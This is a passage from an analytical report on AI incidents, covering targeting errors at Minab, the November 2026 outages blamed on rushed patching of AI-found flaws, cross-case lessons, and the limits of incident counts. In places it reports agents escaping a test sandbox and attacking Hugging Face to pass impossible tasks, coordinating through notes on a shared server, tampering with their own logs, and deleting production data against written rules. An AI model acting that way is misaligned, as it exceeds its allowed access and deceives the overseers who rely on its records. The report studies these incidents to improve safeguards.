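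The error rate may also rise when staff have less time. Suppose 5% of the entries on the original list are wrong and checks normally catch 90% of them, which leaves the 0.5% above. If the list becomes ten times longer while the staff and the deadline stay the same, staff have a tenth of the time for each target. The checks might then catch only 80% of the wrong entries, which would leave 1%.

| Targets (illustrative) | Wrong entries on the list | Share the checks catch | Wrong strikes |
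|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 90% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 90% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 99% | 0.5 |

If the share of errors caught by the checks falls from 90% to 80%, the number of wrong strikes doubles, because one error in five gets through instead of one in ten. The last row shows how good the checks would have to be for a tenfold increase in targets to cause no additional mistakes. AI could conceivably make them that good, since it doesn't tire and can compare every entry with every available image. Sankar's argument about consistency supports this possibility. But the checks would have to improve a great deal, and at Minab they apparently got worse.

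Striking the same 1,000 targets over several weeks would have given people time to learn from the first mistake. Without that learning, a constant error rate would produce the same total number of wrong strikes at either speed. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. If the remaining strikes had been days away, somebody could have searched the list for other converted buildings. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary calls for a rule that would require a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm.

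The best available figures on the volume of strikes come from Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Banner and Backbone summarises the Airwars count of strikes attributed to US forces, which rose from 64 in the two years before Maven to 153 in the two years after. Documented civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79, or from 0.39 to 0.52 per strike. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 to the increase in deaths per strike.

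These figures don't show that Maven caused either increase. In the same period the US government loosened its targeting rules, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities" and made more use of contractors. The number of strikes Maven supported is still classified. The figures do weaken the claim that AI-supported targeting had already made war safer for civilians, since Airwars found no evidence that Maven reduced harm there.

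Some targeting experts want software to compare each proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. This check would probably have been useful at Minab, and it would take very little time per target. But someone would need time to review what it flags, and it would miss any school that the public sources also miss. Staff would have to know about these gaps, or they might trust the check the way some of them trusted Maven.

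## The outages of November 2026 and the repair of flaws found by AI

By the autumn of 2026, AI models were finding security flaws in software faster than people could carefully repair them. Between 12 and 18 November, several large American computer systems failed, and some officials and bankers blamed hurried patches (changes to a program, often made to remove a security flaw). There is good evidence that hurried patching caused the outage at the National Security Agency (NSA), but much less evidence that it caused the others.

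### What failed and why

| Service | When | Public explanation | Link to a hurried security patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 (email, Teams and other office services) | 12 November, for nearly 24 hours | A dormant defect, a shift in traffic and too few servers | None known |
| US air traffic control | 13 November, for nearly five hours | Work on a router flooded an old network with data | None known |
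| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November, from morning to evening | A "software bug" | Suspected |
| The NSA's classified internal network | 17 November, with effects into the next day | Maintenance, which the director of national intelligence linked to security patches | Officially confirmed |
| Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay | Between 16 and 18 November, for some hours | An internal update | Unclear |

A separate technical failure disrupted United Airlines flights, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026).

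Microsoft has explained its outage in the most detail. In July it had installed a fix on its gateway servers, which direct customers' traffic to the office services. The fix contained a defect that could make a server stop responding under heavy load. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft released the fix gradually over several weeks and that it then ran worldwide for months without trouble. Load tests missed the defect because they mostly used weaker machines, and the defect was worse on newer ones with more processor cores.

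On 12 November an automatic system moved Teams traffic onto the gateways that also handled email, while about 14% of the servers were out of service. A defect froze some servers, their traffic moved to others, and those froze too. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the gateway servers in North America were unresponsive at the worst point. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI tools as causes. A repair caused the outage, but there is no sign that it was rushed.

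The air traffic failure began during ordinary maintenance, while the contractor L3Harris was replacing a copper line with fibre at a remote site in Arkansas. The older network started to receive about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Radio and radar became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that manage flights between airports, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide. Operators cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, though not all because of the grounding, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

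Los Angeles Times' *What caused the national ground stop?* (2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy at first blamed "1980s little copper lines". He was also asking Congress for another $50 billion to modernise the system, so it suited him to stress its age. Two days later, investigators were examining the routers and their installation but had not found the root cause. The router maker's parent company said the equipment was working as configured. None of these accounts involves a security flaw.

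JPMorgan Chase described its problem as a software bug and said there was no evidence that it was "cyber-related". The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports 'software bug' is disrupting transactions* reports that customers of other banks had trouble too, but that JPMorgan said this happened only when they were dealing with Chase. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* cites an FBI official who traced the disruption to software that the bank had released the same day. That software could have been a security patch, but it could also have been a new feature or a routine change.

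JPMorgan has not confirmed that a security patch caused its outage, but other sources make a hurried patch a plausible explanation. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked badly installed patches to "banking outages". *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun story in which three unnamed people said that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress the same thing. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that on 24 November Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed "real-time" AI security patching for recent bank glitches. The main bank regulator called the JPMorgan outage "an isolated incident" and planned a detailed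 review.

### The NSA outage

On 17 November the NSA's internal network, which stores and shares classified information, began working only intermittently. The agency staggered arrivals at its headquarters so that tens of thousands of people would not log in at once and strain the network further. The network was running again the next day, but a source expected full restoration to take another day or two.

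The NSA's statement mentions only "scheduled routine maintenance". But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that urgent updates to PHP had caused some systems "to not come back up when you patch them as expected", according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. PHP is a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and had little reason to invent an embarrassing explanation.

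Clayton said the PHP update had come about ten days earlier, but PHP's developers had released the main patches on 21 October, nearly four weeks before the outage. He may have meant a later update or got the date wrong. One source said the network had been unstable for weeks, according to *NSA Net, agency’s classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (Matishak, 2026), so the patches may have brought down a system that was already in poor condition.

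### Mullin's theory about AI

On the evening of 16 November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested on Fox News that AI might be contributing to the outages. He attributed the theory to an unnamed technology expert, who said AI programs that write and correct their own code set off changes that older systems can't handle. Mullin offered no technical evidence and said he was 98% certain that cyberattacks were not the cause.

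A Fortune headline presented this as an admission that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI". Mullin had said nothing about AI attackers, and none of the affected companies or agencies called the outages an attack. Clayton told a House committee on 18 November that the outages were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*. Some financial firms reported cyberattacks in the following days, but these hit outside suppliers and did not interrupt the firms' services.

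Outsiders still have little to check these statements against. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages. Microsoft's detailed report is an exception.

### From a flaw to an outage

The flaws in PHP show that AI can contribute to an outage without malfunctioning. The security company Calif found them and had built working attacks by early August, partly with AI tools. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the flaws independently, also with AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. People had known about some of the underlying weaknesses since 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit. A Wiz researcher said a human attacker could not have used the bug.

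For about two months the developers and their partners prepared a repair in private. Publishing a patch starts a race to install it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw. Cloudflare, which protects websites, counted thousands of attempted attacks in the hours before the announcement on 21 October, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and soon millions. CISA gave federal civilian agencies until 29 October to install the patches, and told anyone who couldn't update to take their PHP systems offline, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. The NSA had helped issue the urgent warning.

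An operator normally installs a patch on a test copy, checks that everything still works, and then updates the live machines in stages. In *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026), the security executive Yuval Itzchakov said that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without the full testing cycle, and alter parts that everything else depends on. Another program may rely on something the patch changed, or an old server may fail to restart.

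The number of patches adds to the problem. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If one fix in 1,000 broke something important, an organisation that needed all of them would expect 0.17 breakages from the 2025 update and 1.4 from the 2026 one, even if it tested just as carefully. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, and no organisation runs every Microsoft product, but the eightfold increase doesn't depend on either assumption. The rate would probably rise as well, because there would be less time to test each fix.

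Banks have responded by putting more people on patching. Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff patching flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model and hired 1,000 contractors to help them, Forlini reports. More staff can test more patches, but they can't shorten a test that has to run for a week.

In this chain of events, the AI correctly finds real flaws, and the harm comes from what people must then do about them. This is closest to what Hoffmann calls integration harm, in which a working system causes damage because of the setting people put it into. This report counts it as an AI accident only because its definition includes errors in how people rely on AI. Forlini points out that outsiders don't know what output the AI tools gave the staff who approved the patches. If a tool overstated the danger or recommended too many changes at once, its output would be part of the fault.

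### Common-cause failure

Hurried patching also means that many organisations change the same software at nearly the same time. This creates a risk of *common-cause failure*, in which many systems fail together because they depend on the same component. The best-known recent example, which was not an AI failure, happened on 19 July 2024. The security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software, and about 8.5 million of them crashed.

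CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not restart normally. Technicians had to repair them one at a time, often in person. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights, and hospitals, banks and broadcasters were also disrupted. Fewer than 1% of the world's Windows machines crashed, but they included many that large organisations relied on. Customers could not delay that kind of file to test it on a few computers first. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a few thousand machines and waited an hour, the crashes would probably have revealed the error while the damage was still small.

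San Francisco's driverless taxis failed together for a different reason. On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected about 130,000 customers in the city and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo, which operates the taxis, had programmed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed, and some taxis stood still and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

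This could happen without a fault in any individual taxi. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with no working traffic lights that day, so the software could usually handle them. But all the cars ran the same software and depended on the same remote staff, and there were presumably enough staff for a normal day. Human drivers faced the same junctions, but they could decide for themselves without waiting for the same office to reply.

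Nobody has identified a shared component behind the November outages. Other banks' customers had trouble because their payments involved Chase, so this was one failure spreading rather than several failures with a common cause. A serious error in the PHP patches might have caused a much larger failure, with websites around the world going down within days of one another.

### Fast repairs and longer tests

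Delaying repairs gives attackers more time, and they sometimes use it. China-linked hackers used the PHP flaws against targets in four countries and broke into a network linked to the US government, according to *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026). Jeff Collins, who runs the IT company WanAware, told Forlini that anxiety about "the theoretical risk of a breach" was driving a rush to remove flaws. The risk from the PHP flaws wasn't theoretical, but his point is stronger for flaws in general. The security company VulnCheck counted about 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 and knew of real attacks using 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. Some attacks go unnoticed, and it's hard to tell in advance which flaws attackers will choose, but most flaws probably don't justify skipping tests.

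Longer testing has limits too. Microsoft's defect went undetected through weeks of gradual rollout and more than three months of normal use because the tests did not reproduce the conditions that triggered it. Another week of testing would probably not have caught it, but testing on the newer machines might have.

The harm from each mistake also depends on the system. An outage at a bank usually ends within hours, but the bank can't take back stolen customer records. This is a reason to repair most public websites quickly. In a hospital or an air traffic control centre, an outage may be more dangerous than data theft.

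Operators can also gain time for testing. Cloudflare had firewall rules against the PHP attacks in place about nine hours before the public announcement. Such rules block known forms of an attack but don't remove the flaw, so they give only partial protection. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution while staff updated them. This is also an outage, but staff can plan and prepare for it.

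CISA advised operators to patch systems connected to the internet first. The NSA's network is internal, so its PHP software would have been much harder for outsiders to reach than an ordinary website's. The NSA might therefore have been able to test for longer, although an intruder already inside the network could have used the flaws. The NSA has not explained how it weighed these risks.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes online safety, expects the number of patches to peak and then decline as organisations work through the old flaws in their software. He compares the outages to closing a bridge to mend a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. Old code contains a finite number of flaws, but better models may find ones that today's models miss, and programmers keep writing new code. Two days after the main PHP patches came out,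 the developers announced a related flaw that remained in the fully patched versions.

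## What the cases share and where they differ

The harm in the eight cases ranges from the loss of a weekend's car bookings to the deaths of more than 150 people. The cases are not a random sample, so comparing them can show how similar failures recur in different settings but not how common those failures are.

| Case | Category, sector | What started the harm | Safeguards that failed | Who noticed, and when | Could anyone undo it? |
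|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Accident, commercial | An agent's attempt to fix a credential mismatch | Written rules; limits on the token | The owner, within minutes | Data restored after two days |
| Hugging Face | Unexpected behaviour, commercial | OpenAI's agents looking for a way to pass a test | The sandbox; the response to an early alert | Hugging Face, within about two days; OpenAI, after nine | Machines and keys replaced, but copied code stays copied |
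| Badly isolated tests | Unexpected behaviour, commercial | Models under test at Anthropic and AISI | Isolation at Anthropic; no live monitoring at AISI | Anthropic, after up to three months; AISI, after three days | Keys replaceable, copied data not |
| Arup | Misuse, commercial | Criminals | Recognising colleagues by face and voice | The employee, after about a week of payments | The money had already gone |
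| GTG-1002 | Misuse, national security | A group that Anthropic links to China | Claude's refusals; the victims' defences | Anthropic, within two weeks | No, the group had copied the data |
| Monterrey | Misuse, infrastructure | An unidentified intruder | Office network defences; the models' refusals | Gambit Security, weeks later | Control systems unharmed; data theft permanent |
| Minab | Accident, national security | An outdated database entry | Repeated reviews of the site | Pentagon staff, within hours | No |
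| November outages | Accident, infrastructure | Urgent patches (confirmed only at the NSA) | Testing before installation | Users and operators, at once | Mostly, within days |

People notice quickly when something stops working. The car rental firms couldn't look up their bookings, and NSA staff couldn't use their network. Data theft is much harder to notice because the owner still has the original, and the two companies that Anthropic managed to reach after its tests had noticed nothing. Data theft is also harder to undo, since a company can change a stolen password but can't recall a copied file. Minab doesn't fit this pattern, because people knew within hours but could undo nothing.

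### Recurring failures and their exceptions

Excessive permissions matter most in the cases with agents. PocketOS's token covered its whole account, and many of OpenAI's agents shared one credential for the package server, which let them leave notes for each other. The Arup employee had legitimate access to the payment system, though a lower limit on how much one person could send might have reduced the loss. Excessive permissions don't explain Minab, because commanders needed the authority to strike.

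In several cases somebody had already seen a warning sign, but there was no route for it to reach a person who would act on it. An analyst recorded the changes at the Minab site in 2019. OpenAI's staff traced suspicious scanning to their own hacking test two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 tended to use other people's tokens about two months before PocketOS lost its data.

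Hindsight makes such signs look clearer than they were. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff had correctly dismissed, and a team that stops work for every alert will get little done. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this burden but point out that older high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Such a system would record events like the message board an OpenAI team noticed in May. No comparable early sign is public for Monterrey.

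Outsiders often noticed the harm first. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and Gambit Security recovered the Monterrey intruder's scripts. But PocketOS's owner and the Arup employee discovered the losses themselves, and AISI's security monitoring caught its agents. Automatic monitoring has large gaps even for ordinary faults. A study of generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

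Some human checks failed or did not apply. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry, and Amazon's rule that a second person must approve changes did not cover the engineer using Kiro. A reviewer can also have the formal power to object but little freedom to use it. Hoffmann describes NarxCare, an American program that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Its maker emphasises that the score should only inform a doctor's decision, but many states require doctors to consult the program, and in some the police can see its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences therefore defer to the score, and some patients in real pain struggle to get medicine.

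The open-source maintainer who refused malicious code from AISI's test agent is the best counterexample. The maintainer could examine the code itself and was free to reject it. AISI was still uncomfortable with this outcome, because no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

### The AI or the people?

Almost every case has led to an argument about whether the AI or the people were at fault. The OECD's incident monitor, which publishes an AI-written explanation with each entry, attributes the harm in the PocketOS case directly to the agent's "autonomous decision". Crane mostly blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the question of the model's own responsibility for a later article.

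OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the models' malfunction to badly configured test environments. Anthropic maintains that the models did what the test asked, in most cases while mistaking real systems for simulated ones. It also said it would plan its repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a good attitude for fixing things, but for a company that sells models, a faulty test set-up is a less damaging explanation than a faulty model.

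People arguing about these cases use two different tests of blame and often confuse them. The *stand-in test* is whether a competent person in the AI's place would have done the same. Amazon relied on it when arguing that Kiro's mistake could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The *removal test* is whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Lawyers similarly ask whether an injury would have occurred "but for" somebody's act.

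| Case | Would a competent person have done the same? | Would the harm have happened without the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Probably not | Probably not |
| Hugging Face | No | No |
| Monterrey, attempt on the control systems | Yes, with malicious intent and some industrial knowledge | Probably not |
| Minab | Some did, one did not | Unknown |

Both tests point to the agent at PocketOS. Abdelwahab argues that a person knows production and staging mean different things even when the API treats them alike. He adds that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going. Engineers are not always so careful, but a competent one would probably have checked what was on the volume before deleting it. Without the agent, the token would probably have stayed unused in its file that Friday.

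However, the removal test gives the same answer for the token and for Railway's API. The weekend would have been normal if PocketOS had not stored the token or if Railway had delayed the deletion. The test identifies everything the harm depended on, so it can't single out one cause.

In the Hugging Face case, the answers are equally clear for the agents. A competent tester given an impossible task would have reported that it was broken, and nobody would have attacked Hugging Face that weekend if the agents hadn't. But the stand-in test also applies to the staff who let the run continue after the June alert. A careful security team would probably have paused a run that was scanning the company's own network.

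The tests give different answers for Monterrey. Dragos found that the models mainly added speed. An expert intruder would also have recognised the industrial gateway and tried likely passwords, so Claude did nothing that a competent human attacker wouldn't have done. But without Claude, this intruder would probably have overlooked the gateway. The answer also depends on which harm is in question, because thieves stole data in bulk long before they had AI.

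The stand-in test is a poor guide to misuse in general. A model that skilfully does what a criminal wants behaves much like a skilled accomplice, so comparing the two always makes the AI look unimportant, even if the criminal could never have found such an accomplice.

The stand-in test gives two answers for Minab. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was unlikely to be the result of new technology and probably reflected a common human error in wartime. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* goes further, arguing that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake, since people had overlooked subtle changes in satellite images. That argument applies only if somebody set the software to compare the images, and nobody has shown that Maven did this. One human analyst did notice the changes in 2019, but later reviewers left the entry alone.

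The removal test is inconclusive for Minab while the inquiry is secret. Planners working by hand from the same outdated entry might also have chosen the school, or they might have reached it later, after a proper check, or not at all.

The stand-in test also judges one decision at a time, so it misses the effect of volume. A person could have made the Minab mistake, but people without such software would have needed far longer to prepare a thousand targets. The removal test is therefore more useful for preventing harm, while the stand-in test is better for judging how well an AI system behaved. The stand-in test's results can be awkward for the system's maker. Anthropic blames its hacking incidents mainly on the set-up, but it concedes that a human participant who had the same trouble opening an account as Mythos 5 would probably have realised that the package library was real.

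### What a single cause leaves out

OpenAI's repairs in early July show the problem with settling on one cause. The company fixed the flaw in its package server and restarted the tests, but by the next day agents were online again through another weakness. The impossible tasks and the agents' habit of looking for a way round them were also causes.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) treats agent failures as failures of a whole system. It attributes harm to a model's behaviour in combination with its credentials, its tools, the untrusted content it reads and the authority people have delegated to it. The registry covers 487 public records of events involving AI agents and similar systems, disclosed between 2022 and 2026, and codes who acted separately from whether anybody suffered harm. In 380 records the agent acted, in 69 the AI system was the target, and in 36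 a person acted on the system's output. The other two record only what researchers got a system to produce.

They marked the AI's role as debatable in 113 records, nearly a quarter of the total. So the disputes over PocketOS and Minab aren't unusual, and they don't arise only because companies are defending themselves. Even careful readers of the sources with no stake in the event often can't say clearly who acted.

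Kumar and colleagues also matched the records to a standard list of ten ways agents go wrong, such as misuse of a legitimate tool or abuse of a credential. Of the 451 records that the list covers, 350 matched more than one item. This supports the idea that agent failures usually combine several faults, but the items overlap and fixed rules assigned many of the matches, so the true share could be lower. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents. They warn that the registry can't show how well any safeguard works. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't reveal what the safeguards did, which an investigator would need to know.

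An investigator still has to decide whether an event belongs in the AI category. Hoffmann's method traces a "chain of harm" from the use of an AI system to the outcome, and requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The NSA outage might not meet this requirement, because the AI's work led to harm only through patching done by people. An investigator could reasonably leave the outage out of a count of AI harm and still want to know that AI had increased the number of urgent patches.

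One classification scheme that Sidhu and colleagues review handles such doubts sensibly by letting investigators list several technical causes and mark each as "known" or "potential". For Minab, the outdated entry would be a known cause and excessive trust in Maven a potential one. Sidhu and colleagues also want organisations to keep records of approvals, permission changes and the risks that managers accepted, as well as the agent's actions. Without those records, investigators tend to blame whoever acted last, because the last action is the easiest to reconstruct.

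### Safeguards that work across categories

Some safeguards work whatever the cause of an incident, because they don't depend on why a request is made. Narrow permissions are the clearest example, since they restrict a thief with a stolen key as much as a confused AI agent. A payment limit would also restrict an employee deceived by a fake boss.

Separation also helps in all three categories. It keeps an intruder in an office network away from the pumps, an agent under test away from the internet, and a backup out of reach of the request that deletes the original. But at Minab, separation contributed to the problem by keeping the analyst's note out of the target database. Organisations need to separate systems that can do damage while letting warnings pass between them.

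Making actions reversible protects against mistakes that nobody foresaw. Railway's 48-hour delay would have saved PocketOS's data, and holding a large payment gives an employee time to call the real executive. Nobody can reverse a missile strike or the copying of a secret, so in those cases a delay helps only if it comes before the action and somebody uses the time to check.

Independent logs, which the agent or intruder can't alter, shorten the harm and help investigators explain it, though they don't prevent it. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the OpenAI agents they studied were clearly interested in tampering with their own records. Some edited logs on the machines they were using, even though they had worked out that these weren't the copies that counted. At Minab, a record of what Maven displayed, including the date of the intelligence, would settle much of the argument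 between Palantir and the officials. Detailed logs can also expose users' private data, so companies can't keep everything for ever.

OpenAI now recommends several independent, overlapping controls for each security goal. If three independent controls each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in 1,000, but if they rely on the same server, whoever takes over that server may defeat all three. OpenAI's package server had this weakness because it supplied software, formed part of the barrier to the internet and gave the agents somewhere to leave messages.

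Other measures help mainly with one category. Calling an executive back on a known number defeats impersonation but wouldn't have stopped any of the agents. Checking that tasks are solvable and penalising cheating in training address unexpected behaviour. These measures are still worth the effort. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent more incidents like the one at Hugging Face as agents become more capable.

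Classifiers are mainly a defence against misuse, but Hoffmann notes that a filter strict enough to stop a model writing fraudulent emails will probably block some honest ones. Classifiers can also stop an agent that starts hacking on its own, and Anthropic believes its commercial safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its tests. Classifiers would probably not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because deleting a volume is an ordinary administrative task.

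The Pentagon's civilian harm teams are even more specialised. According to Michigan Public (2026), they help draw up lists of places that forces must not strike, including schools and religious sites, and suggest smaller weapons that would do less harm. They would be no use against a fake video call, but the planners at Minab needed a list of schools and did not have one.

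## What incident counts show

Several public databases are meant to give a fuller record of AI incidents than eight chosen cases can. Their totals are rising fast, but one widely used database holds more than six times as many incidents as another.

### Why the totals differ

Volunteers had sent 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database by spring 2026, and 123 named people accounted for 4,932 of them, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Most contributors submit articles they come across. Editors decide whether each article describes an incident and group reports of the same event under one entry. The database accepts alleged harms and near harms that involve an AI system, so the editors don't have to establish that the AI was at fault.

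The OECD's automated monitor receives clusters of news articles and uses language models to classify each one as an incident, a hazard or neither. Articles about one event that appear more than four days apart may become separate entries, so a death could produce one entry when it happens and another when the family sues.

The MIT tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and labels them by cause, type of risk and severity. The labels are useful because the database's own optional categories are often blank, as Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

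| Source | Total in spring 2026 | Who decides what counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,460 incidents | Volunteers and editors | Misses what contributors don't come across |
| OECD monitor | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | Language models | Repeats some events and counts some general articles as events |
| MIT tracker | 1,366 incidents (March) | The AI Incident Database's editors | Has the same gaps as the database |

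The total in the OECD's monitor can overcount some incidents and undercount others. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots played a part in self-harm and found 77 entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three separate cases remained. For 2024, eight entries shrank to one case. But a single entry can also cover many cases. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) covers a study of nearly 700 cases, and OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers more than 300 reports in one month.

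### The AI Index series

The most quoted counts of AI incidents come from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report on the field. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026), the Index counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of about 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 numbered incidents between May and July 2026, almost as many as the AI Index counted for all of 2023. The comparison is rough because the database numbers incidents when they are added, which can be long after they happened.

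Williams and Scurrell consider such figures severe underestimates of the harm, and they are very likely right. They also read the rising counts as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check its safety. That may be true, but the counts alone can't establish it.

### Reports per use

The number of reports depends on three things, which multiply:

reports = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that somebody reports

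The number of reported AI incidents can rise because people use AI more, because a larger share of uses goes wrong, or because a larger share of incidents is reported. The AI Index recorded a 55% rise in reports between 2024 and 2025. If use had tripled over the same period, a figure invented for illustration, reports per use would have fallen by about half.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
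|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 233 | 362 | up 55% |
| Tasks done with AI | 1 billion | 3 billion | three times as many |
| Reports per billion tasks | 233 | 121 | down 48% |

Reports per task fall by about half. Whether harm per task also falls depends on the third factor, the share of harms that people report. If that share fell from 10% in the first year to 5% in the second, the counts of 233 and 362 reports would mean that the true rate rose slightly, from 2,330 to about 2,410 harms per billion tasks. If the share instead rose from 5% to 10%, the same counts would mean that the true rate fell by about three-quarters.

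Mengesha and colleagues used American conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm as a real example. They estimated the number of weekly users and applied OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of its users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. They then applied OpenAI's own assessments of how often its models encourage suicide or self-harm or fail to discourage it. The models did so about 60% of the time until July 2025 and about 8% by the end of that year.

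The number of these conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and the number of bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. So the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%, while the number rose by two-thirds. Chatbots can become safer per use while doing more harm in total, and a regulator needs to know both. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots resemble ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use rose while harm per use fell at only 59%, and assigned most of the remaining probability to "unclassifiable".

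Press attention can also raise a count, as databases draw on news reports and newspapers report what databases publish. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database's blog said that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported this as the finding of a study, under a headline about fraud "on an industrial scale". *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this example. The database's founder, Sean McGregor, is a co-author of the paper.

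Definitions matter just as much. Including the OECD's hazards as well as its incidents would raise the total from 9,218 to 14,530, an increase of 58% with no new events. That increase is slightly more than a year's growth in the AI Index.

### Harms that reach no database

Before an event appears in a public database, somebody must notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and disclose it. A contributor or news service must then pick it up, and it must fit the database's definition of an incident. If 70% of harms got through each of these six stages, only about 12% would reach the database (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). The 70% is a made-up figure for illustration, and the real share probably varies enormously between types of harm.

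Incident counts miss events that nobody knows happened. For example, two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-ins.

Incidents at businesses are harder to count because firms have little to gain from disclosing them. A firm that announces it lost data to its own agent may also lose customers or investors. The PocketOS case is public because the company's founder was angry enough to post about it, and much of what is known about the case involving Amazon's Kiro came from four people who spoke to a newspaper. Other firms have presumably restored a backup after a similar incident without disclosing it.

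In national security, secrecy is often a legal duty. If an officer removes a wrong target from an AI-supported list, the only record is probably classified. Even a good reporting procedure may leave military cases out. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran ten incidents through a procedure they had designed for deciding which ones need international attention. The procedure discarded the military AI targeting case at an early step because it follows existing legal exemptions.

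The incidents that get counted tend to be sudden, dramatic events reported in English. Mengesha and colleagues contrast these with a credit-scoring program that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Its harm is real but spread thinly over many people, and the lender may replace the program before anybody identifies the problem.

### Self-driving cars, where the miles are known

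California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues used these records to check how much one can learn from a count based on press reports. They took 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering July 2014 to February 2025, and applied methods that public-health agencies use to track an epidemic when the data are late and incomplete.

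One analysis described the frequency of incidents as stable (p = 0.775). When incidents were weighted by severity, from 1 point for a negligible one to 50 for a severe one, the trend was upward but only marginally significant (p = 0.078). If there were no real trend, chance would still produce one at least this strong about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

The severity result deserves little weight. The labels come from a field meant for effects on national security. No incident has the top label, although the data include fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018. Only three incidents reached 10 points, and one of these was a set of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, rather than a crash.

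The claim that incident frequency is stable is doubtful too. Abraham and colleagues estimate that the number of incidents per month grows by 0.006 each month. Over 128 months, that is a rise of nearly 0.8 incidents a month in a series that averages about 0.6, so the trend is hard to call flat. In a second model in the same paper, designed for counts, frequency rises by a statistically significant 44% or so every three years (p = 0.007). Abraham and colleagues caution that the two analyses are not directly comparable, but the second looks more believable.

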